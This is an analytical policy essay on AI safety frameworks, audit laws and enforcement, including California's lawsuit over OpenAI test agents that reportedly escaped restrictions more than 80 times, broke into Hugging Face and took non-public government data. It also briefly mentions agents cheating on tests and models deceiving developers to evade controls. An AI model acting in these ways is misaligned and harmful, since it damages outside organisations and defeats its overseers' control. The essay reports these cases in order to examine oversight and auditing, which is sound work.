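On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes two claims, that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law and that it created a public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* noted that no court had yet ruled on either claim.

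In the unfair competition claim, Bonta alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and that it let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. According to CBS News, he contrasts the warning signs with OpenAI's assurances that it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight. A published framework could be relevant to a claim like this, because a company that promises careful testing but doesn't do it may have misled the public.

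The nuisance claim bears more directly on safety. California argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the testing's social value. Under that argument, OpenAI could have complied fully with its framework and still created a nuisance if the framework allowed too much risk. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test, in a flawed environment, models it knew to be dangerous.

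How foreseeable the attack was is debatable. OpenAI knew by early July that agents had escaped their restrictions more than once, so another escape was easy to imagine, but the flaws the agents used against Hugging Face were new. A court might care more about whether OpenAI should have expected some kind of break-in than about whether it could have predicted this one.

Bonta also describes the attack as one of 80 known incidents. According to IBTimes UK, this figure comes from the complaint, which alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were the company's own reports, and they don't amount to 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

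OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said the company takes misalignment seriously and would keep working with the attorney general. Even if other companies have the same problem, that doesn't make OpenAI's testing safe. Bonta's office complains that OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions about the incidents.

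The state wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000 per defendant. The court might count violations differently, but an order about testing would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

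Other states have also demanded answers. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 states that accuse the company of operating an experimental model without adequate safeguards or oversight. The announcement describes OpenAI as "releasing" the model in July, but OpenAI says the model was in internal testing. The difference matters for determining which rules applied.

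### The missing discussion of Claude Mythos

The dispute over Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is almost the reverse of the Hugging Face case. A critic has identified a plausible breach of a specific rule, but the breach, if there was one, reveals very little about the model.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to publish a discussion of the risks when it publicly deployed a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significant extra risk. The current version has much the same publication requirements. Anthropic published its discussion of Mythos on 7 April, the day it announced the model and six weeks after employees began using it.

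The case against Anthropic depends mainly on whether giving a model to outside companies counts as public deployment, a term Anthropic's policy didn't define. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* points out that some of Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos for several weeks before the announcement. If that was public deployment, Anthropic should have published its risk discussion then.

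One commenter on the essay thought public deployment naturally meant that ordinary members of the public could use the model. On that reading, Anthropic hadn't publicly deployed Mythos even on 7 April, so the rule didn't require a discussion. Other commenters replied that Anthropic had cited the rule in its system card when explaining why it was publishing one. The first commenter suggested that somebody might have copied that paragraph from an earlier card, or written it when Anthropic still planned a general release.

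The essay concludes that Anthropic probably breached the public deployment rule but leaves open whether it breached the rule for internal models. The 30 days would begin only when Anthropic determined that Mythos posed significant extra risk, and the policy set no deadline for deciding this. If Anthropic made that determination on or before 8 March, the discussion was late. If it did so later, or never, there was no breach. Anthropic judged the risk from a misaligned Mythos to be very low but higher than for earlier models, so it is debatable whether the increase was "significant".

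An auditor with access to Anthropic's records could quickly settle part of this by checking when the partners got the model and whether anyone had recorded a determination, but would still have to decide what "public deployment" meant. Neither the essay nor the comments under it include a reply from Anthropic.

If the critic is right that Anthropic missed both deadlines, publishing late made Mythos no more capable and no more likely to misbehave. The delay could still have mattered to people outside the company, who had less time to challenge the analysis while partners were already using the model. The critic calls the exercise nitpicking, except as evidence of whether Anthropic can follow a checklist. He again makes the argument from discipline, that a company that gets easy things right is more likely to get hard things right, but a single late document is weak evidence of how a company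 will handle the hard things.

The essay's author asked Claude Opus 4.6, another Anthropic model, to assess the case. According to its answer, which the essay includes, Anthropic conceded in its risk update that it hadn't been aware of the level of risk Mythos posed when it first chose to use the model internally. This is more worrying, though it may not have been a breach. The policy would have allowed it, because it didn't require Anthropic to assess whether an internal model posed significant extra risk before employees began using it. Someone concerned about danger would still want to know why Anthropic was unaware of the risk and what Mythos had access to in the meantime.

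The author proposes closing this gap by requiring companies to make the determination before internal use begins. Version 3.4 still counts the 30 days from the determination, so a company could take months to make it and still meet the deadline.

### An approved aircraft and an approved safety case

Official investigators have spent much longer examining cases in aviation. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a false reading from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

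Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed fatally after the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the design as compliant. In its final report, published in September 2020, the US House transportation committee treated the crashes as evidence that the regulatory system needed repair. One weakness was that federal guidance allowed Boeing to assume pilots would react to the kind of fault involved in the crashes within about four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012.

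The 737 MAX's certification rested partly on weak rules and partly on false information. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA, and admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS. An AI auditor can guard against deception by getting better access to the company, but better access won't correct a bad assumption that the framework permits.

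The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod is a bigger problem for proposals to replace compliance checks with safety cases. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft, with another company acting as independent adviser, and the Ministry of Defence had accepted it.

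Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that led to the fire. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified. Many of those involved assumed that an aircraft with some thirty years of service was "safe anyway", so they treated the safety case as paperwork to finish rather than a search for problems.

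The safety case would have passed a check that it existed and had the right approvals, but somebody who read it closely and asked about the open hazards might have caught the problem. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep such documents but make them shorter and easier to understand. He proposed calling them "risk cases", presumably because people writing a "safety case" already know what it is supposed to conclude.

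This is relevant to OpenAI's new requirement that every research job using agents have an approved safety case before it starts. If staff write hundreds of these cases and nearly all the jobs go ahead, they could easily start to assume the jobs are safe anyway. An auditor could look for signs of this by checking how often reviewers reject a case, and whether the rejected ones come back with a safer plan or just better wording.

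### Injuries can be counted

Like the accidents that Rae and Alexander studied, the 737 MAX and Nimrod accidents show that compliance sometimes fails to ensure safety. They don't show how often, because investigators don't report on the many approved aircraft that land safely.

Research on OHSAS 18001, the workplace safety standard, avoids this problem by comparing injuries at certified and uncertified workplaces. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel estimated that certification reduced injuries by 20%, which is the best evidence here to set against the two aircraft cases, but the other large study found no clear improvement after certification. Both studies used years of records on thousands of injuries or workplaces.

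Nobody could test an AI framework this way, because the test would require about 640 catastrophes. On simple assumptions, researchers comparing equally large certified and uncertified groups need that many events in total for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction at the usual level of statistical significance. A hundred workplaces that would each have about five injuries a year without certification would supply 640 injuries in around a year and a half.

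Researchers could count near misses, such as an agent escaping its permitted environment. They could start with OpenAI's 80 reported losses of control. If companies recorded such events in the same way, researchers could eventually find out whether companies with stricter frameworks or better compliance had fewer of them.

Unlike a workplace injury, which the worker usually notices, an agent's misbehaviour may go unseen unless the company searches for it. After the breach, OpenAI used improved monitoring to examine millions of records of its models' past work. A company that had looked less hard would have found fewer incidents and might have appeared safer. An auditor could help by checking how much of its agents' activity each company monitors, since a company that reports no incidents may have well-behaved agents or may not be watching them. Near misses may also be a poor guide to catastrophes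 if most come from agents cheating on tests and the worst disasters would have other causes.

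## What laws and voluntary agreements ask auditors to certify

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Only Illinois will require an outside auditor to check that they do, and its first audits are more than a year away. None of the three laws requires anyone to confirm that a model is safe before it goes on sale.

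The main duties in these laws apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10²⁶ calculations. The table compares the state laws with the main European and federal instruments as of December 2026.

| Instrument and status | Subject | Standard | Examiner | Timing | Can a bad finding stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The developer's framework, reports and conduct | The developer's own framework, and rules on disclosure | The attorney general, with no regular audit | Reports by the day of release, enforcement afterwards | No, but a court can impose a fine |
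| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | The same | The same | The attorney general, while a new state office collects reports | The same | No, but a court can impose a fine |
| Illinois SB 315, with audits from 1 January 2028 | Compliance and internal controls | The act's section on frameworks, which includes following one's own | An independent auditor hired by the developer | Once a year, whenever releases happen | No, but a court can impose a fine |
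| California SB 813, in force from 1 January 2027 | Controls needed to comply with state law, or a system's risks | State law, or methods that the verifier proposes | A verifier with the state's approval, if the developer wants one | Whenever the developer chooses | No |
| California AB 1405, on a registry of auditors | The auditors | Registration requirements | The state | Not tied to a release | No |
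| EU Code of Practice, voluntary | The model's systemic risks and safeguards | Criteria that the developer sets and justifies | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | Before release and afterwards | Yes, because the developer promises not to proceed |
| EU AI Act, with Commission powers since August 2026 | The developer's compliance and the model's risks | The act | The European Commission or its experts | Mostly after release | Yes, the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
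| Federal FRONTIER Act, a bill | Reportedly, whether safeguards are sufficient | Open until a final text passes | Independent bodies | Open | Open |
| White House accord, voluntary | Internal controls | The signatories' commitments | An outside auditor and a board committee | Not tied to a release | No legal power to do so |
| Executive Order 14409 | Unreleased models | Access alone sets none | The federal government | Before release | Access alone gives no veto |

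### Answering for one's own framework

California and New York have made developers' voluntary safety commitments enforceable. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to implement and comply with the framework it publishes, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), if a developer breaks its own framework, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

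Neither state requires an audit, as the law firm Cooley points out. The attorney general would have to learn of a breach from an employee, an incident or the developer's own documents. New York also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. This rule may be as useful to a buyer as the duty to comply. For example, a company could break it by writing in a system card that staff tested the final version of a model when they had not.

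New York's legislature originally passed a bill that was much closer to a safety standard. The 2025 bill, as published by the New York State Senate, required a developer's written protocol to contain reasonable protections that "would appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm". According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the bill also barred a developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of such harm, which included the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. An auditor working from that text would have had to judge the model's risk.

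The governor signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers. She signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended act omits both the ban and the requirement that protections appropriately reduce risk. It requires a developer to describe how it handles ten subjects, such as thresholds, safeguards and the security of its models' weights, and then to do what it described.

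Suppose a developer's framework sets the threshold for requiring classifiers too high. As the framework allows, the developer releases a model without classifiers, and the model can guide a beginner through most of the steps of making a nerve agent. A court could have asked whether the release was unreasonably risky under the 2025 bill, but under the amended act the developer hasn't broken its duty to comply with its framework.

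### The Illinois audit clause

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law requires independent auditors to examine the developers of the most advanced AI models, rather than the models themselves. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) loosely describes it as the first American law to require independent audits of those models.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires each large developer to hire a third party every year to perform "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible have enough authority. The auditor can see unredacted documents. Neither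 the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings.

This clause does not cover whether safeguards are adequate. The section it refers to requires a developer's framework to describe how the company reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" when it decides whether to deploy a model, so the company must have a way of reviewing safeguards and use it. If a committee reviews weak safeguards as promised and wrongly approves them, the company has still complied.

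Some arguments support a wider reading. The auditor must have experience working with people who know about the safety of advanced models, which would be an odd requirement if the job were only to check records such as the dates on emails. The act also lets a federal law replace its own requirements only if that law provides for audits of a developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks" that are at least roughly equivalent to Illinois's. That suggests lawmakers believed their audits would cover those assessments. Cooley also lists verifying how well safeguards actually work among the things that distinguish AI audits from other audits.

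The clause more naturally reads as requiring a compliance audit, and these arguments don't quite show otherwise. An auditor needs technical staff to tell whether a company ran its tests properly, even if she never asks whether they were the right tests. She can also audit a risk assessment by checking that it followed the framework. Cooley was describing AI audits in general, and its summary of what an Illinois auditor must do doesn't mention the effectiveness of safeguards.

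An auditor could still end up assessing indirectly whether safeguards are adequate. If the framework requires "sufficient" safeguards, the act doesn't specify whether she must judge their sufficiency herself or only check that a committee approved them. The section she audits also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer announces that a model's risk is very low while its own test results suggest otherwise, she should report the mismatch. If the developer's staff honestly and reasonably misjudged the risk, she probably has nothing to report.

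The word "substantially" will also need interpreting. Suppose a company promises 40 tests in its framework and runs 39, but skips the only test of whether the model can help to make a virus more infectious. The company ran 97.5% of the tests it promised, but a competent auditor would list the missing test as a material deviation. The government department should therefore read the list of deviations before it reads the verdict.

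The department may also get the report too late. A developer could release a model in February, receive its audit report in December, and then have another 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer must explain what kind of material it removed and why. California applies the same rule to its developers' documents, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. The Illinois attorney general can also ask for the report, but the act entitles him only to a version "with redactions".

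Nobody can use the act to block a release, even if the audit report is damning. The attorney general can sue for the same amounts as in New York. The penalties are for failing to hold an audit, not for doing badly in one, although a breach that the auditor uncovers may carry its own penalty. The provision closest to a ban on release is a filing requirement. From January 2027, a large developer may not operate an advanced model in Illinois without filing a statement of its names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

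### California's voluntary verifiers

California's governor approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law creates a new category of auditor called an independent verification organisation, which the state recognises as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems. The scheme is voluntary, so no developer has to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*; enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to work out who qualifies.

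Earlier drafts of SB 813 also came closer to requiring a judgement about risk. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises those drafts, under which private bodies would have certified AI models. To qualify, each body would have needed a plan to ensure that risks from the models it certified were acceptably mitigated, and it would have had to withdraw certificates from models that fell short. If someone sued the developer of a certified model over an injury, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise.

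A later draft, analysed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, dropped certification but defined an audit as either a check of compliance with state law or an assessment against "an advanced safety standard". The enacted law kept roughly the first definition, so a "covered AI audit" assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law.

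Lawmakers were probably right to drop the legal presumption. Without an agreed standard, a certifier could have approved a model using methods it had proposed itself, and that approval could have protected the developer in court. Under the enacted law, an audit that meets the state's standards is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide it. But developers now have less reason to volunteer for audits.

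The law still allows a better kind of review. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system in operation, so a developer could hire an approved organisation to judge its safeguards, and the department might find the result very useful. But the same organisation could also carry out a covered AI audit that looked only at controls. Its status with the state would be the same either way, so the department needs to read the terms of the job to see which review it did.

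AB 1405 concerns a registry of AI auditors. Earlier drafts of SB 813 would have taken effect only if AB 1405 also passed, but the final version dropped that condition. A registry might help the department avoid a disreputable auditor, but the fact that an auditor is registered isn't evidence about any model she has examined.

### Instruments that come closer to judging risk

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which include help with weapons, serious cyberattacks and loss of human control. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show compliance. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance another way.

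Under the code's safety and security chapter, a provider identifies the systemic risks of its model and sets criteria for deciding whether each one is acceptable. The criteria are normally measurable tiers, based mainly on what the model can do. The provider justifies the tiers, works out which one the model falls into, and leaves a safety margin in case its tests have missed something. It also has to consider whether the risks are acceptable taken together. It may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must act, for example by adding safeguards and repeating the assessment, or by restricting or withholding the model.

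This is much closer to what the department wants to know, because under the code a provider may release a model only after deciding, in writing, that the particular model's risk is acceptable. But the provider both writes and applies the criteria, so a lenient company could approve a model that a stricter one would hold back. The main protection is that the provider must explain itself to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

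Providers must also bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or they looked early enough and couldn't find anyone suitable. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. The first exception depends on a safety judgement that outside evaluators could have helped check.

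When a provider reassesses its framework, the code requires it to consider separately whether the framework is adequate and whether staff have adhered to it. The provider does this itself, so the reassessment doesn't give the department an outside opinion on either point.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, and order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. But the Commission doesn't have to approve a model before release, so a lack of action against a model doesn't mean the Commission has found it safe.

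The proposed FRONTIER Act in the United States would reportedly have independent bodies verify whether a developer's safeguards are sufficient, a judgement that the Illinois clause leaves to the company. The value of this check would depend largely on what the safeguards had to be sufficient for and what happened when a verifier found that they weren't.

The bill also defines a critical safety incident more broadly than the state laws do. In Illinois and New York, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. *The FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, counts loss of control or theft of a model's weights even without such harm. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so under the state definitions the break-in would be an incident only if it fitted another category. The most likely one covers a model that deceives its developer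 to get round controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but it excludes tests designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking rather than deception, so lawyers could have disputed whether the exclusion applied.

Researchers who want to count near misses would therefore learn much more under the federal wording. The state laws cover a narrower range of incidents but require developers to report them quickly. Illinois and New York give developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

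On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that has no legal force. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Checking internal controls is close to a compliance review, so the accord may extend the Illinois approach to companies' other commitments without doing much to get auditors to assess the risk of a particular model.

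Executive Order 14409 covers the federal government's access to models before release. That is the right time to test a model, but a company could truthfully announce that the government had access even if the testers ran out of time or were alarmed by what they found. The department should ask its colleagues in government what the testers found.

### Why a company might promise less

A law that punishes a company for breaking its own framework gives the company a reason to write one that is hard to break. Suppose two developers each plan twelve tests of a new model, and each skips one to meet a launch date. The first had committed in its framework to running all twelve on the final version, while the second had promised only "appropriate testing". Skipping the test poses the same risk to the public in both cases, but only the first developer has clearly broken the law.

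Even a well-meaning company's lawyers will notice that vague promises are harder to break. A company that makes 40 precise promises, with an independent 5% chance each year of accidentally breaking any one of them, has about an 87% chance of breaking at least one that year (1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87). If it rewrites 30 of them so loosely that almost any conduct would satisfy them, the chance falls to about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40) without any change to its tests or safeguards.

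The fines are small for companies of this size, so they may not be the main worry. Cooley warns that an audit report could show regulators where to look for violations, and that its findings could be used as evidence in lawsuits. California is already suing OpenAI partly over what the company said about its testing. A precise promise can therefore expose a company to losses much larger than the fine for breaking it.

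A company can also protect itself by putting its ambitious goals in a voluntary framework and its minimum legal duties in a separate document, then arguing that the law refers only to the second. OpenAI and Anthropic already have separate documents for legal compliance. The different legal definitions of catastrophic risk are a good enough reason for this, but an auditor's pass could end up covering the less demanding document.

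It is hard to tell how strong the incentive is in practice. xAI loosened its framework in August 2025, before California's governor had signed SB 53, so companies can make their frameworks vaguer without a law prompting them. Grading the same companies' frameworks from before and after January 2026 by the same criteria would help, but it would still be hard to separate the law's effect from everything else that changed that year.

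Several things discourage vague frameworks. The laws list subjects that every framework has to cover, so a company can't leave out its thresholds. New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles these subjects, while Illinois requires it only to describe how the developer "approaches" them. If New York's attorney general takes "in detail" seriously, a vague framework could violate the law there, and a company that wants a single framework for the whole country would have to write it to New York's standard. Outside graders also give better marks for firm commitments, and an Illinois auditor could report which clauses she found too vague to test.

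The most reliable remedy would be a minimum standard that a company can't lower by rewriting its own safety framework. New York's 2025 bill included such a standard, its ban on unreasonable risk, though the ban would have been hard to apply.

### Disclosure first

There are decent arguments for starting with disclosure. New York's legislators noted, in findings published by the State Senate, that the major developers already had frameworks but that not all of them gave consistent and sufficient information. Sensible rules are hard to write until outsiders can see what companies already do. A court can also decide whether a company ran a promised test far more easily than whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster is too high. In New York and Illinois, a company that loosens its framework will have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days, which neither Google DeepMind nor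 xAI clearly did in 2025.

The defence is convincing only if lawmakers revisit these laws, and there are some signs that they meant to. State officials must report every year on what they have learned and recommend any changes to the law, starting in 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. California's legislators admitted the limits of their approach in the findings of SB 53, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025). They wanted more transparency, "but collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

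The practical objection is that no accepted standard exists for auditing catastrophic risk from AI. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for financial statements and internal controls, but nobody has agreed how many people should attack a classifier, for how long, or how much they may find before an auditor should object. California might help by identifying criteria for its verifiers, but its deadline for doing so is 1 January 2028, the day the Illinois audit duty begins.

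This is a reason to keep adequacy out of compulsory audits for now, since a verdict on whether safeguards are adequate would depend heavily on which auditor the company chose. But it also weakens verdicts on compliance. One auditor could test five controls and another fifty, and both could claim to have followed best practice. A buyer comparing two clean reports wouldn't know that one was much weaker evidence of compliance.

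Audits should probably begin before a standard is finished, because auditors are likely to learn what works by doing audits that other people then criticise. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one. The department could ask a developer to hold a trial audit in 2027 and share the full report, including the list of what the auditor didn't examine.
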